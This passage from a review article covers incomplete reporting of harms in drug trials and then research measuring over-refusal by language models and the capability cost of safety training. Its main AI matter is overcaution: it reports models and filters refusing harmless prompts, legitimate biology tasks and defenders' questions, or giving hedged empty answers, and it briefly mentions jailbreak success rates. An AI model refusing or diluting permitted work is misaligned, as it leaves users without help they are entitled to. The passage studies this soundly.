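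There is better evidence that passive collection, in which researchers wait for patients to mention a problem, finds fewer events than asking does. Researchers relied at least partly on this method in 62% of the trials that Phillips and colleagues reviewed, and only 29% of all the reports described what prompts, such as questions or diaries, the researchers used.

Patients' expectations also affect which symptoms they volunteer. Ioannidis and colleagues cite evidence that people may report a symptom more often if the consent form warned them about it. In trials of anti-inflammatory painkillers, patients reported more adverse events, and more of them withdrew, when the drug was compared with another active drug than when it was compared with a placebo. Presumably they were more willing to complain when they knew they weren't taking a placebo.

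After recording an event, an investigator may decide that it was unrelated to the treatment. That judgement is risky if the investigator knows which treatment the patient received and already believes it to be harmless. Phillips and colleagues read 184 reports and found that 89% did not specify who had made the judgement. Only nine specified an assessor who was unaware of the treatment. However, only 8% of the reports used the judgement to choose which events to publish. The practice is therefore poorly documented, but there is little evidence that it accounts for much of the gap. The experts whom Junqueira and colleagues surveyed for the 2022 revision did not agree to add a separate checklist item about such judgements.

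Lack of space, a more familiar excuse, may explain why authors summarise harms, but it hardly explains why they omit the number of deaths, which takes one line. A trial can produce more adverse events than it has patients, and journals will not print them all. Authors can put a full table in an online appendix, but 76 of the 184 reports did not refer readers to an appendix for adverse events. Ioannidis and colleagues also suggested making room by shortening the discussion, which they considered typically the most poorly structured part of a trial report.

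Journals could require that line, but Junqueira and colleagues note that the instructions for authors at key journals do not mention the harms extension. None of the 184 reports that Phillips and colleagues reviewed cited it, and neither did any of the 175 that Zheng and colleagues reviewed, though authors can follow a guideline without citing it. The 41 blood pressure trials that did so badly in Hodkinson and colleagues' comparison may be more telling. All of them appeared in journals that endorsed the main CONSORT checklist, but that checklist said little about harms, and endorsing it evidently wasn't enough. It is uncertain whether insisting on the harms extension would have led these journals to publish better reports, since none of these reviews compared journals that insisted on it with journals that didn't.

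### Sponsors and Study 329

A company that sells a drug has an obvious reason to play down the drug's harms. Study 329 shows how a company can do this even when trial staff have recorded them.

SmithKline Beecham, now part of GlaxoSmithKline, sponsored a trial of the antidepressant paroxetine in 275 children and adolescents with depression. The first article on the trial, published in 2001, implied that the drug was safe and effective for them. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, a critique of medical ghostwriting, draws on company documents released during a legal case. It reports that a writer at a medical communications company produced every draft from a summary of the sponsor's report, with limited input from the named authors. Her name appeared in the small print, with thanks for "editorial assistance". SmithKline Beecham then sent the article to doctors who were prescribing paroxetine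 for uses that regulators had not approved.

In 2004 the attorney general of New York sued the company for consumer fraud, alleging that it had suppressed and misreported trial data. *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)* describes how other researchers reanalysed the trial years later. They obtained the original case report forms, on which trial staff record what happens to each patient, for 34% of the participants. They judged that the original researchers had mislabelled some events, for example by classing some suicidal events as "mood lability", or mood swings. The new team concluded that the trial had shown neither that the drug worked nor that it was safe.

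So a parent or doctor could have read a table of adverse events and still missed the most important event. A rule requiring the table to list every event would not have helped, because these events could be listed under a milder name. The researchers needed the forms to find the error.

Sponsors' interests are only part of the explanation. *Identification, collection, and reporting of harms among non-industry-sponsored randomized clinical trials* examined drug trials without industry sponsors in critically ill patients and found that only half of the articles mentioned adverse events in the introduction. *An analysis of controlled human infection studies registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* covers trials that deliberately infect volunteers. It found that publicly funded studies were more likely than others to give inconsistent numbers of people with serious adverse events. That comparison rests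 on three inconsistent records, so it can't show that public funders are worse.

Studies of massage also often leave out harms, even though massage has no manufacturer with a patent to protect. *Harms of massage in persons with cancer or receiving treatment for cancer* (Kjerulf, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) found that 34 of 63 studies reported nothing about adverse events. Pooling the studies that did report them gave no sign that massage increased the risk, but none of those studies tested deep massage.

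Researchers without a sponsor may still want their treatment to work. Ioannidis and colleagues opened the 2004 guideline by quoting an editorial's warning that reporting harms may bring "more trouble and discredit than the fame and glory" of reporting benefits. Ioannidis and Lau's survey offers weak evidence of this. When a trial had found a statistically significant benefit, the share of the results section about harms was 3.8% smaller. That result was barely statistically significant, and it doesn't show what motivated the researchers.

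### Eleven poor practices

In 2004 Ioannidis and colleagues listed eleven common ways of reporting harms badly. The examples in this table come from an invented trial in which 200 people take a new sleeping pill and 200 take a placebo.

| Problem | What the authors do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Vague or lumped together | Use generic phrases | "The pill was generally well tolerated." |
| | Give no separate figures for each group | "Eleven participants fell", with no mention of who had taken the pill |
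| | Add up all types of event | "90 events with the pill and 70 with placebo", including both nightmares and seizures |
| | Ignore severity | "Twelve falls", in which a stumble counts the same as a broken hip |
| Filtered | List only events above a certain frequency | With a 3% threshold, five seizures among the 200 people on the pill disappear |
| | List only statistically significant differences | Six people sleepwalk with the pill and one with placebo, but the difference could be chance, so the authors omit it |
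| | Leave out some of the people assigned to a group | The authors count harms only in people who finished, not in those who quit because of dizziness |
| Missing detail | Give averages without extreme values | The median liver test is normal, although three people have results ten times too high |
| | Ignore timing | "Ten people had severe insomnia", without saying that it began when they stopped taking the pill |
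| | Don't separate single from repeated events | "Forty people fell", although ten of them fell every week |
| | Mention significance without counts | "Falls did not differ significantly between the groups." |

Several of these practices persisted in the leading journals. In Phillips and colleagues' review, 84% of the reports did not give the number of adverse events, as opposed to the number of people who had at least one. 26% of the reports selected events by frequency, and 47% included significance tests that the trials were too small to support. Of the articles that Riveros and colleagues examined, 15% reported only adverse events with statistically significant differences.

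Filters can remove almost all adverse events from a trial's public reports. For *Opportunities for selective reporting of harms in randomized clinical trials*, Mayo-Wilson, Fusco and colleagues (2019) obtained the manufacturer's full report of a trial of quetiapine for bipolar depression, which listed 316 different kinds of adverse event. Including every event that affected at least 1% of any group would have put 126 in the public reports. Instead, the public reports that stated a criterion included only events that affected at least 10% of patients on quetiapine and were twice as common as with placebo, which left five. That rule would exclude an event that affected 30% of patients on the drug and 16% on placebo.

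Mayo-Wilson and colleagues found no evidence that the researchers in any of the 28 trials they studied had chosen their criteria for reporting harms in advance. There may be good reasons for leaving out a single case of hay fever, but someone who has already seen the results can pick a threshold that happens to exclude an awkward event, and the published article will still look orderly.

### Does the missing information change the answer?

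Adding unpublished data often doesn't change the conclusion about a harm, at least when researchers combine several trials. Golder and colleagues found 20 pooled analyses that other researchers had calculated both from published studies alone and with unpublished studies added. The extra data made the estimate of harm more precise in 15 of them, but in most cases the direction and statistical significance did not change markedly. Three analyses that had found a nonsignificant increase in risk became statistically significant, and one that had been significant no longer was.

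*Benefits and harms of Risperidone and Paliperidone*, an analysis of 35 studies of two antipsychotic drugs, gives a similar result. The companies' reports contained 650 serious adverse events, while the journal articles contained only 82. But the relative risks, which compare how common the events were with and without the drugs, did not differ significantly between the two sources.

This is possible because omissions can affect both groups equally. Suppose 40 of 1,000 patients faint on a drug and 20 of 1,000 faint on placebo. If an article reports only half the cases in each group, readers see 20 and 10. They correctly conclude that the drug doubles the risk of fainting, but they think it makes an extra 10 people in every 1,000 faint when the true number is 20. A patient deciding whether a small benefit is worth the risk needs to know the true number of extra cases. With as few as 82 events,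 the articles may also leave so much uncertainty that even a real difference in relative risk would be hard to detect.

Golder and colleagues warn readers not to be too reassured by their 20 analyses, a tiny sample of the thousands that exist. They also directly compared published and unpublished studies in 24 analyses. In eight of these, the two sets pointed in opposite directions, although neither consistently made treatments look more harmful. The team also cites reviews of the flu drug oseltamivir (Tamiflu) and the antidepressant reboxetine whose conclusions changed greatly once the reviewers added unpublished data. Golder and colleagues do not believe reviewers will ever be able to predict when this will happen.

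## How is over-refusal measured, and how much does safety training cause?

Researchers measure over-refusal by asking a model harmless questions and counting how many it declines. Everyday questions are of little use for this, because models decline very few of them. The questions need to look harmful, like "How do I kill a Python process?", which is about stopping a computer program. A test usually has four steps:

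1. Write harmless prompts that share words or subject matter with harmful ones.
2. Add harmful prompts to go with them. Without these, a model that answered everything, including requests for bomb recipes, would get a perfect score.
3. Give both sets to the model and have a judge sort its responses into full answers, partial answers and refusals. The judge may be a person, a list of phrases such as "I cannot", or another AI model.
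4. Divide the number of harmless prompts that the model refused by the number of harmless prompts in the test.

An over-refusal benchmark measures how often one model over-refuses. To find out how much of that safety training caused, researchers also have to test the same model without the training. Most benchmark papers compare finished models with one another instead.

### XSTest and OR-Bench

Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) created *XSTest*, the first dedicated test of over-refusal. They wrote 250 harmless prompts by hand, 25 for each of ten types. One type uses words with two meanings ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"), and others concern video games, historical events or the private details of fictional characters. The team also made 200 harmful prompts by changing the harmless ones as little as possible. For example, they changed a question about killing a Python process to one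 about killing a person.

Two people labelled every response. Llama 2, a chat model from Meta, fully refused 38% of the harmless prompts and partially refused another 21.6%. In a typical partial refusal, it declined to promote "killing time" at an airport and then suggested ways to pass the time there. Some of these refusals were due to its system prompt, a standing instruction that a developer places before every conversation. Without it, full refusals fell to 14% and partial refusals to 15.6%. Meta dropped the system prompt after criticism that included an early version of this research.

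Röttger and colleagues also tested a small model from Mistral with and without a safety instruction. The instruction raised full refusals of harmful prompts from 23.5% to 87.5%. It also raised full refusals of harmless prompts from 0.8% to 9.6%, and partial refusals from 0.8% to 9.2%. Because only the instruction differed, it must have caused the increase.

*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) reports that XSTest had become too easy because newer models answered nearly all of its harmless prompts. The team used Mixtral, an open model with few safety restrictions, to write 2,000 harmful prompts in each of ten categories and rewrite each one as five milder prompts. Three other models then voted on whether each milder prompt was harmless. This left 80,000 prompts, including one about legal ways for users to keep their assets private. From these, the team selected about 1,000 hard prompts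 that at least three of the largest or newest models had refused, and added 600 harmful prompts.

Cui and colleagues tested 32 models, whose refusal rates on the hard prompts ranged from 3.0% for Llama 3.1 70B to 99.8% for Claude 2.1. Models that refused a larger share of harmful prompts generally refused a larger share of harmless ones too. The rank correlation was 0.89, where 1 would mean that both measures put the models in the same order.

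### One model, many rates

The rate depends heavily on the prompts. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open-weight models on four sets of prompts. Here are their results for Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, alongside those of two other teams:

| Harmless prompts | Refused by Llama 3 8B | Source |
|---|---|---|
| BOLD, based on sentences from Wikipedia | 2.8% | Al Hasan and Biswas |
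| 100 prompts from XSTest | 5% | *Addition by Subtraction* |
| OR-Bench, full set | 11.1% | Al Hasan and Biswas |
| OR-Bench, hard set | 69.3% | Cui and colleagues |

(Al Hasan and Biswas also report 4.22% for this model on XSTest, but that is probably too low. No whole number of refusals out of 250 gives 4.22%, whereas 19 out of 450 does, so they seem to have divided by all the prompts, including the harmful ones. Nineteen out of 250 would be 7.6%.)

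The hard set is a poor guide to over-refusal in ordinary use. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that it amplifies the results and recommend the full set instead. The hard set is also unfair to the models used to select it, because prompts were included on the basis that those models refused them. Later models may do better partly because they weren't used in the selection.

Al Hasan and Biswas disagree with Cui and colleagues about the trade-off between safety and over-refusal. They found almost no correlation (−0.03) between how often models refused harmless prompts and how often they gave harmful answers. Their main example is Airavata, an Indian model that refused 40.7% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts but still gave harmful answers to 11.7% of the harmful ones. Qwen 2.5 7B refused only 0.8% of the harmless prompts and gave harmful answers to only 0.16% of the harmful ones.

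Airavata alone has a large effect on the result. Without it, the published figures give a correlation of about −0.4, which suggests a moderate trade-off. The two teams also measured different things. Cui and colleagues counted refusals of harmful prompts, while Al Hasan and Biswas counted harmful answers, and a model can respond to a harmful prompt without refusing or giving a harmful answer. It seems that a model that refuses a lot isn't necessarily safe, but that the trade-off still exists.

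*AOR-Bench* (2026) extends these tests from text to models that take audio. On this benchmark, Qwen3-Omni refused 48.8% of harmless queries that resembled harmful ones. Refusal rates changed noticeably with the system prompt, so a figure for an audio model is hard to interpret without knowing which prompt was used.

### How harmless words become refusal triggers

Röttger and colleagues suspected that models had learned crude rules, such as refusing any prompt that mentions "killing". They couldn't easily check, because the developers had not published their training data. Xue and colleagues ran the training themselves to test their idea that a model also learns to refuse the harmless wording in harmful prompts. They call such wording "refusal triggers". For example, a request for help with a fake testimonial video contains the harmless phrases "can you help me" and "create a video".

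To isolate the triggers, they had GPT-4o rewrite the harmful training prompts to be harmless. A prompt about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about getting documents out of it legally. A version of Llama 3 8B modified to refuse very little refused 3.6% of the rewritten prompts. After training on refusals alone, it refused all of them. When refusals had a fifth of the weight in training and helpful answers to harmless prompts had the rest, it refused 71%. That fell to 45% when GPT-4o reworded the prompts to be much less like the originals.

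Developers usually try to prevent over-refusal by mixing harmless examples into the training. Xue and colleagues argue that this works badly if the examples are too unlike the triggers. They compared about 22,000 general examples from a dataset called Alpaca with just 248 examples made from the triggers:

| | Before training | Refusals plus 22,000 general examples | Refusals plus 248 matched examples |
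|---|---|---|---|
| Hard OR-Bench prompts refused | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| General requests refused | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| School maths problems refused | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Harmful prompts answered | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

The matched examples prevented much of the over-refusal, though the model also answered more harmful prompts. Every refusal rate for this model was higher than before training, although the paper describes the remedy as bringing refusals below that level. Refusals fell below it in a few tests with other training methods. For instance, Llama 2's refusal rate on one set of harmless prompts fell from 56% to 39%.

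It matters that the harmless examples resemble the triggers. When the team replaced the matched examples with looser paraphrases, refusals of general requests rose from 21% to between 55% and 60%. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but weaker evidence of how strong it is in commercial models. Those models presumably had gentler training, because a chatbot that refused 96% of school maths problems would not be commercially viable.

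Research on network defenders fits this account. Campbell and colleagues tried to predict which of the defenders' prompts a model would refuse. Predictions based on a numerical summary of each prompt's meaning scored 0.83, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Those based on attack-related words and claims of authorisation scored only 0.57. So the models were responding to a general resemblance to harmful requests, not just to particular words.

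The names of groups may also trigger refusals. In Al Hasan and Biswas's tests, Llama 3.1 8B refused 8.6% of the harmless prompts in one set, but 16.3% of those that mentioned Jewish people. An earlier Llama model refused to respond to someone who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish, on the grounds that a response might seem discriminatory.

### Over-refusal by training method

The training method matters as well as the examples. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained three base models in three ways. The first was plain supervised fine-tuning. In the second, the examples also included reasoning about whether the request was safe. The third was ORPO, a form of preference optimisation, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers to the same prompt. They then counted refusals of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts:

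| | Base model | Plain fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0% | 59.6% | 42.8% | 34.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.4% | 36.0% | 0.8% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.2% | 62.4% | 24.0% | 32.0% |

Training therefore added between 0.4 and 53.6 percentage points. Nguyen and colleagues single out the 31.6% for Gemma with ORPO as a failure, although plain fine-tuning did slightly worse. ORPO also gave much better protection against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Gemma gave harmful answers to 3.4% of them after ORPO and 44.2% after plain fine-tuning.

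The increases are measured against a base model, which has not learned to hold a conversation, so they reflect all of the fine-tuning. For two of the methods, that included 16,000 harmless examples as well as 4,000 prompts from a safety dataset. A model trained on the harmless examples alone would have shown what the safety examples added. The team also detected refusals by searching for set phrases, so a base model that rambles without answering isn't counted as refusing. ORPO needed paired answers and was therefore trained on a different set of 11,179 prompts, which may explain some of the difference between its results and those of the other methods.

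The comparison between plain fine-tuning and fine-tuning with reasoning is cleaner, and it shows that over-refusal can fall without a loss of protection. Adding reasoning reduced over-refusal in all three models. On StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, Llama's harmful answers fell from 34.3% to 6.7% and Gemma's from 31.0% to 7.9%. Qwen's fell from 7.4% to 4.3%, which could be chance. On the jailbreaks, Gemma improved, while Llama and Qwen changed little. Improvement was probably easier because plain fine-tuning had done so badly. Even with reasoning, 37% to 45% of the jailbreaks succeeded, so none of these models was well protected.

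Other researchers start with a finished model and measure how an additional defence changes it. *Addition by Subtraction* tested defences on Llama 3 8B, which already had Meta's safety training and refused 5% of the harmless prompts. Deep Refusal, an existing defence, raised that rate to 48%. With Circuit Breaker, another existing defence, the rate was 4%, and with the paper's own method it was 1%. Because the baseline model already had Meta's training, the changes from 5% measure only the effect of each added defence.

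Extra protection also causes more over-refusal in some models than in others. When Cui and colleagues instructed several models to be both helpful and safe, GPT-3.5 Turbo refused about 35% more of the harmful prompts and 55% more of the harmless ones. For Mistral Large, the increases were about 20% and 10%.

### Who decides that a prompt is harmless?

Every over-refusal rate depends on someone's decision about which ambiguous prompts a model should answer. A user who claims to own a small shop, for instance, might ask about popular shoplifting methods. OpenAI has used a request like this as an example of one that a model should answer, but a shoplifter could send the same request word for word.

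For XSTest, Röttger and colleagues chose prompts that they themselves considered clearly safe. Even so, they thought a developer might reasonably want a model to refuse some of them. A question about staging a massacre for a TV show is harmless, but if a model answers it, people can disguise harmful requests as fiction. They also wrote that exaggerated caution "does not obviously cause harm itself", but a refusal might harm someone who needs help defending a network during an attack.

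OR-Bench used a majority vote of three models to decide which prompts were harmless. Compared with expert labels, the panel passed 16% of harmful prompts as harmless. Cui and colleagues calculate that less than 2% of the final prompts would be harmful. At 1.8%, that is about 1,400 of the 80,000 prompts, more than the whole hard set. The hard set was chosen from prompts that several models refused, and models are more likely to refuse harmful prompts, so the mislabeled ones would tend to end up there. Some of the refusals counted as over-refusals in the hard set may therefore be correct.

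The choice of panel also matters. Cui and colleagues left out Claude 3 Opus because it was too conservative and disagreed with the other models. In their tests, it refused 91% of the hard prompts, while Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was on the panel, refused 88%.

The judge may not check whether a prompt is harmless, because researchers have already decided that it is. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) tells its judge that each prompt sounds harmful but is benign. This makes the judge more consistent, but nobody notices if a prompt is actually harmful.

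Two biology benchmarks show how far experts can differ. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) uses sets of three prompts that ask for the same protein-design task with targets of increasing risk. One set asks for a protein that binds to a human protein, then to a tuberculosis protein, and then to a toxin from *Staphylococcus* bacteria. A model's score is its refusal rate for the riskiest targets minus its refusal rate for the harmless ones, so refusing the toxin task counts in its favour.

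By contrast, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026), in *BioSecBench-Refusal*, include a very similar task among their legitimate ones. The task is to design small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, as researchers do when developing antivenom. A model that refused both tasks would look too strict on this benchmark and well calibrated on the other. Wintermute and colleagues accept that their legitimate tasks are not "perfectly safe" and argue that there is no single correct refusal rate, because a public chatbot and a service for verified scientists need different standards.

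*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) tries to make refusal decisions more explicit. It proposes rating a request by how much it would contribute to an attack, how dangerous that attack would be, how useful the answer is to defenders, how often legitimate users ask for it, and how technically complex it is. Developers would still have to weigh these ratings against each other, but a critic could object to a particular rating, which is hard to do when a request is only labeled "harmless".

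### What counts as a refusal?

The cheapest judge is a list of phrases, and it makes some silly mistakes. When somebody asked how to dispose of a dead hamster, GPT-4 began its answer with "I'm sorry to hear about your hamster", and the phrase list counted that as a refusal. Röttger and colleagues compared three judges on the same responses to harmless prompts:

| | People (full or partial refusal) | Phrase list | GPT-4 as judge (full or partial refusal) |
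|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 with its system prompt | 59.6% | 48.4% | 36.0% |
| GPT-4 | 8.4% | 13.2% | 6.4% |

The phrase list undercounted refusals for one model and overcounted them for the other. All three judges agreed on which model was worse, so automatic judges may be good enough for ranking models that differ this much. They are less suitable for deciding whether training raised a refusal rate from 6% to 9%.

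Newer AI judges agree better with each other. Al Hasan and Biswas used two judges from different developers, and the over-refusal rates the two measured across models were almost perfectly correlated (0.99). The correlation for harmful answers was only 0.36. Over-refusal may therefore be easier to measure than the reduction in harmful answers that accompanies it.

A judge's errors can also cancel out. Campbell and colleagues used a phrase list to detect refusals and checked it by hand on 200 responses. The list flagged 50% as refusals, while people found 35%. The team concluded that its rates were upper bounds, but its figures imply that the list wrongly flagged about 35 of the 100 responses it counted as refusals and missed about five refusals among the other 100. In the full set of prompts, the list flagged a much smaller share of responses, so missed refusals would offset more of the false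 ones. If the same error rates held there, the true overall rate would still be about 12%, the figure the team reported.

Diluted answers are a harder problem than phrase lists because researchers disagree about how to classify them. Suppose a model won't explain how to smash a piñata and suggests decorating it instead. That is a full refusal under XSTest's rules, but it would probably get a 2, for a "soft/partial refusal", on the five-point scale in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026). XSTest also counts any direct attempt to answer as full compliance, however inaccurate or irrelevant the answer, so a model could get a perfect score while leaving out every useful detail.

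Across all the prompts in RefusalBench, the models refused about 30% and gave hedged, incomplete answers to another 15.8%. Hedged answers were more common for harmless targets than for the riskiest ones, where models tended to refuse outright. Some hedging may be justified for a borderline request, but it is hard to justify when the target is an ordinary human protein.

Training a model to lower its refusal count could easily produce more of these empty answers. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* uses such a count in training, with a judge that looks for direct refusals like "I'm sorry, I can't do that". But it averages this with a second reward, for helpfulness, which should discourage empty answers.

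### Training on the test

XSTest has been public since 2023, and researchers now use it for training. *Addition by Subtraction* used 150 of the 250 harmless prompts for training and the other 100 for testing. The model had not seen those 100, but the same people had written them to the same ten patterns. Its 1% refusal rate shows that it can handle prompts like XSTest's, and perhaps not much more. The undefended model refused only five of the 100 test prompts and the defended model refused one, an improvement of four prompts.

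Röttger and colleagues warned that their test can reveal a model's weaknesses but can't prove its strengths. This warning matters more now that good scores are easy to get. Qwen 2.5 72B, for example, refused none of the prompts when Al Hasan and Biswas tested it. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) still uses killing a Python process as its example of a prompt that models wrongly refuse. By now, a model could easily have learned the right response to that prompt without becoming any less prone to over-refusal generally.

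Cui and colleagues plan to keep generating new prompts, which should make memorising the test less useful but also makes scores harder to compare from year to year. Wintermute and colleagues keep most of their tasks private for biosecurity reasons, which also keeps the tasks out of training data. But this makes it hard for other researchers to check whether the tasks are as legitimate as the team believes.

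### Professionals turned away

The best evidence from real work comes from the network defenders' contest, because nobody wrote its prompts for a test. Campbell and colleagues found that models refused 30.5% of prompts with attack-related words such as "exploit" or "payload", against 11.2% of the others. They refused 50% of prompts that contained such words and also claimed authorisation. When the team removed the claims of authorisation from prompts that had them, refusals fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, which suggests that the claims themselves made refusal more likely, perhaps because attackers make them too. These rates are for single prompts. A student could reword a refused request, so the rates don't show how many students went without help.

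In biology, the measured refusal rates come from constructed tasks. Wintermute and colleagues adapted 61 legitimate tasks from published research and gave them to 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74%. The team also wrote 46 hazardous tasks, such as producing a protein that turns out to be a toxin, with the hazard concealed in the accompanying data. Most combinations refused these less often than the legitimate tasks. The safeguards could therefore block someone working on an antivenom but not someone making a toxin.

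Safety training caused only some of these refusals. Most came from filters that blocked the request before the model could respond. With GPT-5.5, for example, filters blocked 40% of the legitimate tasks and the model itself refused 4%. Weidener and colleagues found something similar. Refusals by the 19 models they tested ranged from under 1% to about 95%, and 99.8% of those from Anthropic's models carried the same standard reason, which points to a filter. A biologist may not care which part of the system refused, but a researcher who attributes the whole rate to safety training will greatly overestimate its effect. (The researchers behind both benchmarks work mainly for companies in this field, which may well want fewer refusals.)

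Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic narrowed its biology filter to reduce false positives, so the company evidently thought the filter was blocking too much. But the cut of about 85% is relative, so it doesn't show how many biologists the filter had turned away.

There are also many anecdotes about over-refusal. In 2023 a user on Hacker News complained that Claude 2.1 had refused to help kill a Python process. Weidener and colleagues recall getting useful answers from one company's model and flat refusals from another's in the same week, on tasks that biologists consider routine. Complaints like these led researchers to build the benchmarks, but the complaints can't provide a refusal rate because nobody counted the requests that went through.

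## What do models lose when they are trained to be safe?

Safety training may make a model answer some harmless questions worse, even if it still answers all of them. Researchers test for this by giving the model the same exams in subjects such as mathematics, science and programming before and after the training. Some have found almost no loss, while one team's model lost two-thirds of its score. Much of the difference seems to come from how each team did the training.

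### The alignment tax before 2025

The term "alignment tax" originally covered more than lower test scores. The *alignment tax* entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, lists a 2017 article by Eliezer Yudkowsky about the extra time it would take to develop an aligned system. In *Current work in AI alignment*, Christiano (2020) used the term for the disadvantages of insisting on AI systems that are aligned with human values. These could be delay, extra computing or worse performance.

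Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, tested models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Before each task, they placed a 4,600-word prompt containing 14 invented conversations with a well-behaved assistant. Small models generally did worse with the prompt, presumably because it confused them, but large models did about as well with it as without it. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, notes an exception on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, where the drop in performance did not depend on model size.

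OpenAI's InstructGPT brought the term into wider use. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on example answers written by contractors, then used reinforcement learning to reward the kinds of answer the contractors preferred. Scores on several standard tests fell. The team then mixed some of the original pre-training text into the reinforcement learning. These are the scores of the largest model, with no worked examples in the prompt:

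| | GPT-3 | After example answers | After reinforcement learning | With pre-training text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage (SQuAD v2) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| Counting and comparing facts in a passage (DROP) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French-to-English translation | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| Choosing a sensible ending (HellaSwag) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

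The remedy worked well on three of these tests but barely helped on DROP, where most of the loss had come from the example answers. Some of the losses may be due to how the answers were phrased. SQuAD and DROP are scored by overlap with a short reference answer, so a correct answer in a full sentence can lose marks. When the prompt included worked examples, which show the expected form, the final model came much closer to GPT-3 on DROP (33.3 against 35.3). But phrasing probably doesn't explain all of the losses, because even with worked examples, the SQuAD score fell from 69.8 to 52.0 before the team added the pre-training text.

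InstructGPT was trained mainly to follow instructions, so these losses aren't due to safety training alone. The same is true of the gains in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), which reported "severe" taxes in small models but "alignment bonuses" in models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. After training, these larger models did better on tests without worked examples and as well as before on tests with them. Perhaps they had only become better at recognising what kind of answer was wanted.

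*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) found substantial losses in models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind InstructGPT. The losses grew as the models earned more reward. Of the remedies the paper compared, averaging the model's weights from before and after RLHF gave the best balance between earning reward and limiting the losses.

### The "safety tax" on reasoning models

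A reasoning model writes out long working before it answers. Training a model to do this can undo its earlier safety training. The open-weight reasoning model s1.1-32B, for example, gave harmful answers to 60.4% of test requests, compared with 16.7% for the chat model it was built from. Developers can add a safety step afterwards, and *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured what models lose as a result.

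Researchers trained s1.1-32B on 1,000 safety examples in five passes. One dataset, DirectRefusal, pairs each harmful request with a short, fixed thought and a refusal, while the other, SafeChain, contains long reasoning.

| | Original chat model | s1.1-32B | After DirectRefusal | After SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (AIME 2024) | 16.7% | 40.0% | 13.3% | 30.0% |
| PhD-level science (GPQA) | 40.4% | 58.6% | 35.4% | 51.5% |
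| Harder school maths (MATH-500) | 65.2% | 91.6% | 48.8% | 87.4% |
| Average | 40.8% | 63.4% | 32.5% | 56.3% |
| Harmful answers | 16.7% | 60.4% | 0.8% | 30.8% |

Training on DirectRefusal lowered the model's reasoning score by 31 points, more than the reasoning training had added. Training on SafeChain lowered it by only seven, but the model still gave harmful answers to almost a third of the requests, so it is hard to say which dataset offers the better trade-off. Canale suggests measuring how much ability a model loses in reaching a fixed level of safety, which would make such comparisons fairer.

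Huang and colleagues also tested two other 32-billion-parameter models on GPQA. DirectRefusal lowered each model's score by about 15 points. SafeChain lowered the DeepSeek model's score by one point, or two questions out of 198, and LIMO's by eight points. LIMO's rate of harmful answers also rose slightly after SafeChain, from 29.5% to 30.5%, so it lost ability without becoming safer.

Another DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain reasoning, which Huang and colleagues suspected was why it did so little damage to the DeepSeek model. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea on the smaller s1.1-7B. They trained it on three safety datasets, then repeated the training with versions of the datasets that the model had rewritten in its own words. Before the safety training, the model averaged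 57.8% on four reasoning tests.

| Safety dataset | After training on the original wording | After training on the model's own wording |
|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% |

All six versions gave safe responses to at least 96% of the harmful requests on average, up from 38%. Rephrasing therefore prevented much of the damage from two of the datasets while barely reducing safety. It made little difference with STAR-1, and even the best version was nine points worse than the original model.

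The sizes of these losses are less certain. Xie and colleagues allowed each model 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) for its reasoning and answer together, so a model that reasoned at length could run out before answering. Even before the safety training, s1.1-7B scored only 28.7% on MMLU-Pro, a test of 14 subjects, while an ordinary chat model of the same size scored 57.4%. The token limit or the marking may have lowered the reasoning model's score.

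The average also gives all four tests equal weight, although MMLU-Pro has 12,032 questions and GPQA has 198. DirectRefusal lowered this average by 39 points. If every question counted equally, the drop would have been about 23 points.

### Safety training that cost little

Several experiments suggest that safety fine-tuning does not always cause a loss, although *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as a loss that it will "inevitably" cause.

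Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, used the same DirectRefusal data that had done so much damage, but restricted how the training could change the model. Full fine-tuning can alter every number in a weight matrix *W*. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes *W* and adds a correction:

*W*′ = *W* + (α/*r*)*BA*

Training adjusts only the matrices *B* and *A*. The rank *r* limits how complicated the correction can be, and α sets its scale. At rank 1, *B* is a single column and *A* a single row. For a 4,000 × 4,000 matrix, training then adjusts 8,000 numbers instead of 16 million.

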